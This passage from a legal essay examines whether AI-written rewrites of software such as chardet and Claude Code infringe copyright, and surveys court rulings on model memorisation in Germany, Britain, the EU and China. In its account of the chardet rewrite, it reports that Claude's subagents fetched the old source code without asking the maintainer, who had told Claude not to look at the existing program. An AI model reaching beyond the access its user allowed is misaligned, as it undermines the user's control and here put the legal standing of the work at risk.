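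Defenders of the practice can reply that training is a very weak form of access. A program in the training data is one of an enormous number of texts, each of which changes the weights slightly, whereas a model with the source code in its prompt can draw on every line as it writes. Heather Meeker, a lawyer, similarly argues in *The Chardet Controversy* that no human developer can be completely insulated from public code. She suggests that a model could even help as a "neutral actor" between the person who writes the specification and the person responsible for the new program, but a model that can reproduce the original from its training is hardly neutral.

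Because models memorize some of their training data, training a model on a program differs only in degree from putting the program in its prompt. The experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which models rebuilt software projects from descriptions alone, was close to a clean room. On some projects much of Claude Fable 5's code still matched the original, while little of GPT-5.6 Sol's did on any of them. "Weak access" may therefore describe one model's exposure to a program accurately and another's very badly. Telling a model to ignore the original doesn't rule out copying from memory, because the instruction leaves the weights unchanged.

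A programmer who read the code years ago is in a similar position. A careful company would keep that person off the clean team, but no rule stops them from writing a competing program. The copyright owner could show access but would still have to prove that the new program contains protected expression. NEC won even though Kaneko had done more than read the original.

Models differ from such programmers in two ways that matter in court. People tend to remember how a program worked and forget its wording, whereas a model may reproduce long stretches exactly. A programmer can also testify, as Davidian did about the microcode, but a model's explanation of where its code came from is very weak evidence.

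Lawyers can test a model in ways they can't test a person. They can give it the opening lines of the original and see whether it supplies the rest, or have it write the new program a hundred times. The defendant's case suffers badly if the model reproduces the original and benefits if it doesn't, although another prompt might have produced the original.

I think a model trained on the original can write a lawful replacement but can't provide the proof that a clean team does.

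### Four kinds of exposure

In practice, a model's contact with the original can take several forms. Each gives the two sides different evidence about copying in fact:

| Arrangement | Evidence of access | Can the defendant show independent creation? |
|---|---|---|
| The original is in the prompt | Direct | Hardly ever |
| The original was only in the training data | Strong, if the owner can prove what was in the data | Perhaps, but not by pointing to a separation |
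| One model reads the original and writes a specification for another | The specification, plus anything in the second model's training data | Yes, if the specification is clean and the second model was not trained on the original |
| The model was trained without the original | None, unless a copy slipped in | Yes |

The owner must prove substantial similarity in every case, and the test for it doesn't change.

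**If the original program is in the prompt,** the defendant can't plausibly deny copying in fact, so the dispute is about what the new program contains. A low similarity score from text-comparison software won't settle that dispute. Corbet gives the example of a translation from Python into Lisp, a very different programming language, which most people would still regard as derived from the original. Putting the source code into the prompt also makes a copy, which needs a licence or a defence such as fair use. Open-source licences generally permit this copying, though they may set conditions for the finished program.

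Some developers have a model rewrite an existing program one piece at a time. Digital Law Online argues that each intermediate version infringes, and that perhaps only an extraordinary step such as a clean room can keep later versions from infringing too, though it concedes that no case has decided this. The argument is persuasive for versions that still contain old code or keep the original's protected structure. It goes too far if it also covers a final version that contains neither, since a derivative work must incorporate some of the original's expression.

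**When the original was only in the training data,** the parties can seriously dispute copying in fact. The copyright owner will look for odd details that the program's function can't explain, such as the comment "The forgetful first, the proud last". The defendant will point to memorization tests and to other programs that solve the problem in the same way.

**A specification written by a model** affects both parts of the claim. It gives the owner a way to explain how copying could have happened, and any protected structure in it may make the finished programs substantially similar. Reed Smith asks whether AI agents could do both teams' work. Running them in separate sessions keeps the source code out of the second session's prompt, and complete logs would be better evidence of this than a programmer's promise. But if both sessions use a model that was trained on the original, separating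 them doesn't remove that exposure.

**A model trained without the original** is the closest equivalent of the traditional clean team. The developer must have removed more than the official copy from the training data, because open-source programs also circulate as modified versions, translations into other programming languages and excerpts in tutorials. If the new program is strikingly similar to the original, a court may infer that one of these remained in the training data, or that the specification included too much of the original.

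Such a model could also do what Davidian did for NEC, even if another model wrote the product. A defendant could run it many times from the same specification and count how often the disputed arrangement appears. If most of the programs contain it, the similarity probably comes from the task. But the owner should read the specification before accepting that conclusion. If the specification includes the rule about proud patients, every program will follow that rule, and a choice the dirty team copied will look like one anybody would have made.

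## What happened when an AI rewrote chardet?

Chardet is a library of code that other programs use to guess a text file's encoding, which is the table that says which stored numbers, called bytes, stand for which characters. For example, the bytes C4 and E3 are the Chinese character 你 in one encoding and the letters Äã in another. Chardet has more than 130 million downloads a month, so many people noticed when its maintainer had an AI model rewrite it in 2026 and then changed its licence.

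Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by translating Mozilla code into Python. He released it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence, and left the public internet in 2011. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, but the LGPL prevented it. Blanchard could not change the licence alone. Debian Linux's copyright file for chardet also lists Netscape, Mozilla, Pilgrim and Ian Cordasco as owners. According to Corbet, Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would relicense the code if he could.

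In early March 2026 Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0, which Anthropic's Claude had written from scratch under his direction. It kept the same name and commands, but its licence was now MIT, which allows reuse on almost any terms. Two days later Pilgrim reappeared to object that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He wrote that the LGPL covers modified versions, and that calling the new code a complete rewrite was "irrelevant" because its makers had "ample exposure" to the old code.

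### How Blanchard ran the rewrite

Blanchard later published an account of the project, with transcripts of his sessions with Claude. He wanted a new licence but also a better program, because version 6 could check only about 11 files a second. He works on chardet in his spare time and thought a rewrite would take him months, but with Claude it took five days. He also hoped that code he had not typed himself would draw less on his memory of the original.

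He required the new version to keep the old commands and not to be based on any GPL or LGPL code. He started with an empty project folder, told Claude not to look at the existing program, and gave it advance permission to run only Git, the tool that records changes to code.

Blanchard calls this an approximation of a clean room. He wrote the specification himself after working on the original chardet for more than a decade, so he knew that program far better than the manager who briefed Altai's programmers had known ADAPTER. Claude could also describe chardet from memory. When Blanchard asked it to, it explained how the "probers" each tested for an encoding or a family of encodings, and how other parts checked whether the bytes formed valid characters. But it left out several probers, got a formula wrong and invented names for steps that the real code only numbers.

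Blanchard thinks these mistakes show that Claude could not reliably reproduce the source code from its training. A memorization test on each old file would have been better evidence. The description also weakens his case, because it shows that Claude had learned the program's structure.

### What Claude read during the work

Opening an old file put its source code directly into Claude's prompt, so Blanchard searched the transcripts for every time this happened. On the first day he refused two attempts by a subagent, a helper that the main model sends off on a smaller task, to list the contents of his old project. Claude read these files on other occasions:

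| Date | What Claude read | Whose idea it was | What Claude took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard's | Which encodings belong to which era, such as the modern web |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard's | Substitute characters, and which languages use which encodings |
| 26 February | `__init__.py`, from two old versions | Claude's, during a speed comparison Blanchard had requested | The inputs that the old commands accept |
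| 27 February | `universaldetector.py`, 567 lines long, and `__init__.py` | The subagents' | Default settings, a table of encoding names, and the names other programs use |

The reading on 27 February is the most serious. While Claude was making sure that programs written for the old chardet would work with the new one, its subagents fetched the old source code without asking Blanchard. The longer file they fetched contained the system that ran the probers and compared their results, much of which went back to Mozilla. Blanchard admits that he had tried to avoid exactly this exposure. But Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier, and anyone can check what it altered afterwards in the public record of changes. The transcripts show no sign that it opened the files containing the old probers or their statistical tables, apart from a search for encoding names.

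Blanchard also argues that he wrote most of the 567 lines himself. Git attributes 510 of them to him and 32 to Pilgrim. These figures are only a rough guide to who wrote what, because Git attributes a line to the person who last changed it. A maintainer who renames a variable in one of Pilgrim's lines is recorded as its author.

The transcripts are better evidence than a programmer's memory, partly because they contradict Blanchard's first account. He told Pilgrim that he began without access to the old source code, but Willison soon noticed in the published plans that Claude had consulted `charsets.py`.

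### How similar are the two versions?

To compare the versions, Blanchard ran two programs that universities use to catch plagiarism. He made the measurements himself, but he published the material others would need to repeat them.

JPlag breaks code into tokens and ignores variable names and layout, so it can find lightly disguised copies. Most earlier releases of chardet were 81% to 99% similar to the one before. Between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, the average similarity was 0.04% and the maximum was 1.30%.

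The maximum is more useful than the average because nearly all of version 6.0.0's lines, about 293,000 in total, are program-generated tables that pull the average down. One release earlier, the average fell to 3.3% for the same reason, even though Blanchard had carried over the detection code unchanged. The maximum stayed at 80%.

JPlag found three matches between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, totalling 47 tokens. One was a list of imports, though each version imported different components. Another was the standard way to set up a command-line tool. The third paired a list of language codes with a series of settings unrelated to languages.

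Copydetect, which compares files by their "fingerprints", gave higher figures, with an average of 3.30% and a maximum of 59.21%. The maximum came from a three-line file that starts the program and looks much the same in any Python package. The next highest match was 25%, for a file of language data. The old and new detector files matched by 10%, and Blanchard concedes that some of this overlap is substantive. Both files count empty bytes to recognise one family of encodings, and both contain a table of encodings that the program treats as equivalent.

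Blanchard also reports that Git attributes no line of 7.0.0 to Pilgrim, even on its most thorough setting for detecting copied lines. This adds little, since Git would credit Blanchard with any line that Claude had reworded. All three tools mainly detect matching text, and none can rule out that the new program kept the old one's structure.

### Applying the software test

Under abstraction-filtration-comparison, the software test from *Altai*, a court would start with the older program. It would set aside the general idea of using statistics to identify an encoding and look for more specific choices that the original programmers were free to make.

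**Architecture.** The old chardet gave a file's bytes to dozens of probers at once. Each kept a running confidence score, and the prober with the highest score determined the result. For many alphabets, a prober sorted pairs of letters into four classes, from "negative" to "positive". Hebrew had a special system of three probers. If copyright protects any structure in chardet, it is probably this arrangement, and chardet 7 uses none of it. The new version passes each file through 12 stages in order. Each stage either gives a definite answer or narrows the list of possible encodings, and a later stage scores those that remain by how often pairs of bytes occur.

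Blanchard adds that encoding detectors from Google, IBM and a Mozilla engineer use the same broad techniques as chardet 7, which suggests that the task itself leads programmers to them. IBM's detector is weaker evidence of this, because it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as the original chardet. But Pilgrim would need to show that chardet 7 resembles his own program, so the differences in architecture between the two matter more than the techniques other detectors use.

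Some of the data tables contain facts. For example, an old encoding without curly quotation marks needs straight ones instead, and any programmer would make the same substitution. Sorting encodings into eras takes more judgement, but Blanchard wrote the file that does this and can license his own work as he likes.

The table of equivalent encodings is a harder case. Blanchard regards it as factual, but one entry treats ASCII, which has 128 characters, as Windows-1252, which has many more, and that is a sensible convention rather than a fact. A court might still filter the table out because older programs expect chardet to give the same answers. The Federal Circuit's approach in Oracle's case against Google would help Blanchard less, because only the constraints on the first programmer count. Even then, the table is short and would be a small part of chardet.

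Blanchard deliberately kept the command names from chardet's old interface, such as `detect` and `reset`. *Google v. Oracle* left open whether copyright protects such names. If it does, he would have to rely on fair use. Chardet 7 directly replaces chardet 6, which would weaken that defense. But the interface is tiny, and Pilgrim could hardly claim lost sales because the old version was free.

### Did Pilgrim have a case?

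Pilgrim could easily prove access, because Blanchard had worked on the code for years, and Claude had trained on it and read parts of it during the rewrite. Blanchard would struggle to show independent creation.

Pilgrim infers infringement directly from exposure to the old code. The LGPL covers modified versions, as he says, but the dispute is over whether chardet 7 is one. To win, he would have to identify protected expression from the old code that survived in chardet 7.

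Nobody had done so by late March 2026, according to Richard Fontana, who helped write the current versions of the GPL and LGPL. Willison quotes Fontana as seeing no basis for requiring the LGPL on chardet 7, though Fontana would not have chosen the MIT licence. Heather Meeker thinks this analysis is probably right. Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer whom Blanchard cites, would consider the program's architecture as well as any matching text, and accepts that a program with a truly new architecture might be free of the old licence.

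Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, also thought the legal risk was too low to justify rejecting AI-written programs, provided that someone had verified that they weren't very similar to other works. He compared AI to "a blender" whose output nobody could trace to any one source. The comparison understates the risk from models that memorize some of their training data, so his verification condition matters.

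The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *AI And The Ship of Theseus* that if someone throws away all the code and starts again, the result is "a new ship". He admits to being very biased, because he had wanted chardet under a more permissive licence for years. He wrote before Blanchard published the transcripts, and believed Claude had seen only the interface and the tests. His conclusion still seems right for the detection engine, but less certain for the compatibility code that Claude wrote after reading the old file.

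The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, is studying the dispute. Bradley Kuhn, who leads the study, expects it to take a long time and advises anyone who uses chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime. No lawsuit is known to have followed. Blanchard has since replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which places no conditions on users, so it matters less whether anyone owns copyright in the code Claude wrote.

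### The complaint about the name

Much of the anger was about the name. In ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, Luka Kladaric argues that chardet's value lies in its name and people's trust in it. He argues that if the new code is independent, it should have its own identity. Jonathan LaCour, a fellow of the Python Software Foundation, thought there would have been no controversy if the new code had used another name.

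Blanchard agrees that a new name would have avoided most of the trouble. He kept the old one so that millions of installations would automatically get a faster, more accurate program. Many projects would never have switched to a package with a new name.

None of this affects the copyright claim, which depends on whether the new code copies the old, not on whether it is called version 7. Meeker treats the name as a trademark matter and suggests that after so many years Blanchard may effectively control it. But keeping the name put more people at risk. If a court held that the LGPL still applies, companies that had upgraded automatically would be using code on terms they had never checked.

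### Claude Code in Python

Anthropic soon faced a rewriting problem too, after it accidentally published 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude, around the end of March 2026. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that the leak revealed how the tool assembles instructions for a model and carries out a series of actions. The leak did not include the models themselves.

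Copies spread across GitHub, and Anthropic demanded their removal under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of which were legitimate copies of material Anthropic had meant to publish. Within hours, Anthropic reduced its demand to one repository and 96 copies of it.

The Korean developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code from TypeScript into Python overnight. The result, Claw-Code, became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history, and its developers say that independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in it.

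Jin's project is riskier than chardet 7. Blanchard replaced the old architecture, but Jin set out to rewrite the one that the leak had exposed. The absence of matching lines would therefore prove little, especially as Jin also changed the programming language. Chardet's licence also let anyone read and copy the code, whereas Anthropic had never licensed the leaked files. In *Atari v. Nintendo*, the use of illicitly obtained source code weakened the fair-use defence for copying done during development.

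Claw-Code's best defence might be that Anthropic owns less of Claude Code than it appears to. heise's *Claude Code Leak* repeats reports that Claude wrote about 90% of the program, and American copyright law requires a human author. Even if Anthropic owns the structure, someone would still have to filter out the unprotected elements and compare what remains of the two programs. Jenkins considers the claim legally untested.

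Claw-Code was still available on 30 April. By July, the documentation in one copy of the project, *claw code*, described a version written in Rust as the main program and the Python code as a companion. Anthropic is not known to have sued.

### Is Malus a joke?

On 12 March, *MALUS* (Willison, 2026) linked to a website offering "Clean Room as a Service". The site promised that robots would recreate any open-source project as "legally distinct code", with no copyleft and no attribution requirement. Willison called it brutal satire but admitted needing a moment to be sure. Meeker also thought the site was fake, reasoning that no real company would be foolish enough to describe its product that way.

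Malus is satire, but it is also a working paid service. Mike Nolan, one of its two creators, studies the political economy of open-source software. In a press report quoted in the forum thread *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, Nolan says "It works", and a participant in the thread adds that the site takes money.

Its customers would face the same legal questions as Blanchard. Someone has to compare each new program with the old one to decide whether it is "legally distinct", so the website cannot guarantee this in advance for every project. The robots may also have been trained on the code they are replacing.

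### Can copyleft survive?

Copyleft depends on copyright, since a programmer who copies nothing protected can ignore the licence. In practice it has also depended on replacements being hard to write. Critics of the chardet rewrite fear that anyone can now have one model describe a copyleft program and another rebuild it, then release the result on any terms. Blanchard accepts that the concern is legitimate. Corbet thinks such rewriting could threaten every kind of software licence.

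Defenders of rewriting reply that the free software movement began that way. Its founding project, GNU, rewrote the Unix operating system, and many contributors had seen the code they were replacing, according to Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer known as antirez. This is a good answer to anyone who calls rewriting illegitimate, but not to anyone worried about how little work a rewrite now takes, since GNU took many people years.

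Meeker thinks cost still protects copyleft, because a company that rewrites a program has to maintain the new version alone. She cites a Linux Foundation estimate of $258,000 per release for keeping a private variant of an open-source project. That cost would deter most companies from rewriting the Linux kernel. The argument is less convincing for small libraries, particularly if AI makes maintenance cheaper too. It also doesn't apply to chardet, where the maintainer did the rewriting and kept the users.

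She adds that copyleft was declining long before AI could write code, because companies had learned that they benefited from collaborating. She thinks the main harm would be to dual licensing, in which a company releases software under the GPL and sells exceptions to customers who can't comply with it. Weinberg (2026) is also fairly hopeful, noting that designers of open-source hardware have long shared their work without full copyright protection.

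Some programmers welcome the change because it also applies to closed software. Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software* predicted in March that AI would soon copy the functions of proprietary programs, and that their makers would have to sell support and legal responsibility instead. In October Brandon Thomas released free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, written with Claude Opus 5.5. Thomas calls them clean-room versions, but nobody yet knows how much Claude wrote, according to Guadamuz (2026) in *Recreating Adobe*. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* (2026) describes the replacements as early and incomplete.

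Thomas may have a better claim than Blanchard to a clean-room rewrite. Adobe keeps its source code private, so Claude has probably seen little of it, whereas anyone can train a model on an LGPL library. It is therefore easier to rewrite an open-source program but harder to prove that the rewrite is independent.

Companies tend to be less happy about rewriting when the software is their own. Ronacher cites Vercel, which used AI to recreate the command-line program bash and was then visibly upset when someone did the same to its Next.js. Since late October, users have reported that Claude Code refuses some reverse-engineering tasks when running Opus 5.5. Walled Culture expects people who meet such refusals to switch to models with downloadable weights.

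AI creates a different problem for projects that want to keep copyleft. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) calls copyright a foundation of the legal framework for free software. If nobody owns the copyright in a piece of generated code, nobody can use it to enforce a copyleft licence. The Software Freedom Conservancy has issued recommendations for people whose employers order them to use AI on free software, and some projects refuse all AI-written contributions.

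One of those projects, Asahi Linux, has decided that it needs copyleft more than before. The project, which lets people run Linux on recent Apple computers, announced that it was moving all its code from the MIT licence to the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes its complaint that others had taken unfinished code without credit, or "lazily rewritten" it with AI to hide where it came from. The MIT licence already requires anyone who copies a substantial part of the code to keep the copyright notice, so some of this was probably unlawful before the change. The GPL adds a duty to publish the source code of modified versions, which makes copying easier to spot. The GPL will help against a lazy rewrite that keeps Asahi's structure, but not against one as thorough as chardet 7.

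## How do the answers differ outside the United States?

Copyright is territorial, so each country applies its own law to copying that happens there. A novelist in Berlin who finds pages of their book in a chatbot's answers can sue under German law, even if the developer trained the model in California. A World Trade Organization treaty requires nearly every country to protect expression but not ideas, so courts in most countries compare two works in broadly similar ways.

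Defences vary more from country to country. The European Union has a closed list of exceptions, such as parody and quotation for criticism, rather than a general fair-use defence. A 2019 directive added two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text to find patterns. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* explains that commercial developers can rely on the broader one unless the copyright owner has opted out. Britain's mining exception covers only non-commercial research.

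### Is a model that has memorized a work a copy of it?

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions, a week apart, on whether a model can itself be an infringing copy.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* recounts that the Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, said that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT returned them largely word for word in answer to simple questions. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the models often gave the tokens of the lyrics probabilities close to 100%. If a model gave each token a probability of 99%, it would reproduce a 50-token passage exactly about 60% of the time, so coincidence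 is not a plausible explanation for the matches.

The court held that the memorized lyrics were reproductions inside the model. According to CMS, it did not matter that they existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, because the model could still produce recognizable lyrics from them. Clifford Chance reports that the court compared the model to "lossy" compression, which discards some of a file's detail but keeps enough to rebuild a close copy.

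OpenAI relied on the mining exception, which the court applied to copies made while preparing the training data but not to training itself (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). Analysing a song may require a temporary copy, but in the court's view a copy that stays in the finished model serves no further analysis. OpenAI also argued that rights holders had implicitly consented by putting their works online, but this defence failed too.

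The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and largely upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

The ruling has weaknesses that the appeal could expose. Clifford Chance complains that the court did not clearly separate liability for training, for using the model and for generating outputs, or consider where the training took place. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, questions whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction. That objection seems weaker where a short prompt reliably returns the whole text, since a compressed music file contains a song even though people can't read the file.

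Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image model Stable Diffusion. By trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence that the model was trained in Britain. It dropped its claims over training and outputs, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains, and relied on a British rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

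Getty made the closest English equivalent to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" argument. It claimed that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, even if it contained no photographs, because making the model in Britain would have involved copying Getty's photographs there. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this, reasoning that an infringing copy has to be a copy and that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" isn't one (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

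Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, and in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* she calls the point a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Getty was due to argue it before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the judges found different facts. Smith had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any particular photograph, whereas the Munich judges found that the lyrics were in OpenAI's models. An English judge might well decide that a language model contains a copy if it can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter*, as one Llama model can. If Getty wins its appeal, though, a model could count as an infringing copy under British law even when it has memorized nothing.

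Under the Munich court's approach, safeguards on a chatbot don't make the underlying model lawful. The court looked at what the model could produce without ChatGPT's filters and treated that as evidence of memorization. In *Bartz*, by contrast, Judge Alsup counted in Anthropic's favor the filters that kept copied text from users.

### When does an output infringe?

The main European authority on short extracts is *Infopaq* (2009), which involved a Danish company that monitored newspapers for its clients. The company scanned articles, searched them for a client's keywords and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. The EU's Court of Justice held that even an eleven-word extract could be a reproduction in part, if it expressed "the author's own intellectual creation". Single words don't qualify, but an author can be creative in choosing and combining them. The court left the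 Danish judges to decide whether these extracts met the test.

If Infopaq had searched the novel about the village pharmacist for the word "window", it would have printed "held it up to the window, as if daylight might correct". The first six words are ordinary. The last five begin the joke about daylight and are arguably the novelist's own creation, so a European court could find them protected even though they are a tiny part of the book. An American court would be more likely to ask whether such a small part mattered to the book as a whole.

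English law requires the defendant to have taken a "substantial part" of the work, but English courts have largely adopted *Infopaq*'s reasoning. In 2011 the Court of Appeal accepted that some newspaper headlines could be protected works in themselves. Under *Infopaq*, facts and style are still not protected, and the owner must still prove copying.

The Munich court readily found that ChatGPT's outputs reproduced the lyrics, since they repeated most of them. It was harder to decide who had reproduced them. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court's view was that a simple prompt does not transfer liability to the user. Someone who asks for the words of "Atemlos" supplies none of them. That reasoning is less persuasive when the user pastes in the lyrics or works to get around a filter.

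Smith took a similar view of Stable Diffusion, although in a trademark claim. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* explains that she held Stability responsible for the Getty watermarks in some of the model's images because the company controlled the training data.

The Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian news websites and says that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles. Its example is a 2023 story about a singer, Kozsó, who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that held 1,000 cubic metres of water. As Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts, none of this was in the article. (A pool of those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

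Like Company relies on the right that the 2019 directive gave press publishers over online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. That right does not cover "very short extracts", so a chatbot that repeated eleven creative words might infringe the journalist's copyright but not the publisher's right.

On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, proposed that chatbots should be free to repeat facts from the news. An answer would infringe, however, if it recognisably reused so much of the article's form of expression that the reader no longer needed the original (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Rijo adds that paraphrasing would not automatically protect the provider, and that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license articles to chatbots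 by putting them online for free.

Szpunar thinks a chatbot could also infringe by bypassing a paywall to reach an article. This comes closer to penalising an answer for its source, but the obvious wrong is the unauthorised copy made during retrieval. Someone who later repeats the facts hasn't necessarily infringed anything.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against that use. Google's lawyer had conceded at the March hearing that statistical systems can't completely rule out reproducing existing text, as Hong reported for Courthouse News. Under his test, that concession alone would not make Google liable.

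His approach to news resembles that of the New York judges, who also separate facts from wording. But he considers whether an answer replaces the article when deciding if it infringes, whereas American courts consider lost readers mainly under fair use. He does not think the dolphin summary meets his test. The invented pool can't have been copied from an article that never mentioned it, though it might have misled readers about Kozsó's plans. The court he advises need not follow his opinion and has not yet ruled.

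In China, a dispute over the Japanese superhero Ultraman led to an early ruling on outputs. A Chinese company sold access to an image generator that ran on another firm's model. When the holder of the Chinese rights prompted the generator for Ultraman, it produced recognisable pictures of the character. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that the pictures reproduced the original's distinctive features, some of them in new combinations, and held that the company had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. Ultraman's fame and wide availability online helped to prove access to the original work.

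The court ordered the company to prevent its service from generating such pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan, then about $1,400. It thought the company had been careless, partly because the service gave rights holders no way to complain and did not warn users about infringement. But the judges refused to order the company to delete Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model. They used the familiar evidence of access and similarity to decide whether the outputs infringed, and considered the training data separately.

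### May software be re-created from its behaviour?

Programmers who want to rewrite an existing program have clearer rules in Europe than in the United States. The leading case is *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2012. SAS sold statistical software that customers used by writing scripts in SAS's own programming language. Customers who had built up years of scripts could not easily switch. World Programming, a British company, wrote a replacement that ran the same scripts and gave the same results. It did this by buying licensed copies of SAS's program, running them and studying what they did, and it never saw the source code.

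The Court of Justice held that copyright in a computer program does not protect its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files, because none of these is a form of expression of the program. It reasoned that protecting functions would let a company monopolise ideas. The court left open whether a language or file format might qualify for copyright as a separate work.

They also noted that World Programming might have infringed if it had obtained part of SAS's code and used it to write similar elements. An owner could therefore challenge a replacement program written by a language model that was trained on the original's source code. The owner would still have to show that the new program reproduced protected expression, but the developer could not claim to have learned everything from the old program's behaviour.

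The English courts did rule against World Programming on one point, holding that its manual infringed copyright because it followed the wording of SAS's manual too closely. A model that writes documentation for a replacement program creates the same risk, even if all the new code is clean.

Under the EU's software directive, anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it. A licence can't take that right away. Decompiling a program is subject to stricter conditions. A licensed user may decompile without permission to make an independently written program work with other software, but only if:

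- the necessary information is not already readily available;
- the user decompiles only the parts needed for compatibility; and
- nobody uses the results for another purpose, or to write a program that is substantially similar in its expression.

In 2021 the Court of Justice also allowed a lawful buyer to decompile a program to correct errors, subject to any contract terms on how to do so.

These rules would help a rival replacing the program for telephoning pharmacy patients. The rival could run the program and learn that a proud patient waits two days and then joins the forgetful queue. It could build that behaviour into its own program with less risk than under *Altai*, which leaves unclear whether the queue rules are a method or expression. If add-ons exchange data in an undocumented format, the rival could decompile the relevant part of the program to make its own compatible with them.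 It could not decompile the rest to copy the division into twelve modules.

*SAS* would also help Dan Blanchard defend chardet 7's old command names, since programs written for chardet need them much as SAS customers needed the SAS language. It would help less with the compatibility code that Claude wrote after reading the old source files.

The European right to study a program may not protect a company sued in the United States. SAS also sued World Programming in North Carolina, where it won about $79 million for fraud and breach of the licence terms. World Programming had done much the same thing in both places, but an American court could enforce contractual limits that European law overrides.

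### Publishing in every country at once

None of these courts held that an output infringes merely because the developer trained the model on copyrighted work. Someone who publishes a generated novel or program worldwide can therefore expect courts in each country to compare it with a particular original. An American fair-use argument probably won't work in Europe, where the use must fit a listed exception. A short, distinctive passage could also infringe there, even if an American court would regard it as too small to matter.

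A company that distributes a model faces more risk because, unless the Munich ruling is reversed, it must assume that a model containing memorized text counts as a copy of that text in Germany, wherever it was trained. If so, a German business that downloads the weights makes another copy of the memorized works, even if it never prompts the model for them.

Developers training models in Europe have to respect opt-outs, but it is also uncertain what form these must take, because courts have disagreed. Clifford Chance reports that judges in Hamburg and Denmark at first accepted notices written in ordinary language, but appeal courts then held them ineffective. The Hamburg appeal court based its decision on the technology available in 2021, so a similar notice might be effective now that models can read it.

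*Like Company* may not settle whether training is lawful. Szpunar thinks the mining exception generally permits it, but he advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also calls some of his views on such hypothetical matters provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). If the judges follow his advice, the dispute over memorized lyrics will continue in the German courts, which can refer it to the EU Court of Justice themselves.

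## Who is liable for an infringing output, and who owns a clean one?

Suppose a freelance writer asks a chatbot for a short story about a village pharmacist who receives prescriptions from the future. The model has memorized the imaginary novel with that premise and returns its opening chapter almost word for word. The writer has never heard of the novel and sells the story to a small publisher, which prints it in an anthology. The publisher then lets an airline post the story on its website as free reading for passengers.

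The chapter is plainly similar enough to infringe. The novelist still has to work out whom to sue and how much they might owe.

### The people who passed it on

A direct infringer personally does something that copyright reserves to the owner. The writer copied the chapter by saving it and emailing it to the publisher. The publisher printed and sold it, and the airline copied it to a server and displayed it to the public. None of them knew about the novel, but ignorance didn't protect George Harrison from liability either. Garhart (2026), in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, calls direct infringement a strict-liability standard. If ignorance were an excuse, everyone in the chain would have a reason not to ask where a text came from.

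Arguing that they never had access to the novel is unlikely to help the writer with a chapter this close to the original, because the text still came from the novel through the model. Someone who copies a pirated edition likewise copies the original book. The publisher's permission doesn't protect the airline, because the publisher had no rights to give. A passenger who only reads the story doesn't infringe, because copyright doesn't cover reading.

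### Did the provider make the copy?

The company that runs the chatbot probably has more money than anyone else involved. Its best defence to a claim of direct infringement is that the writer, not the company, made the copy.

Courts require a direct infringer to have engaged in "volitional conduct", a term that dates from early disputes over the internet. In *Netcom* (1995), an internet provider's system had automatically stored infringing material that a user posted, and the court looked for "some element of volition or causation", according to an article in the National Law Review. A defendant must have caused the copy but need not have intended to infringe.

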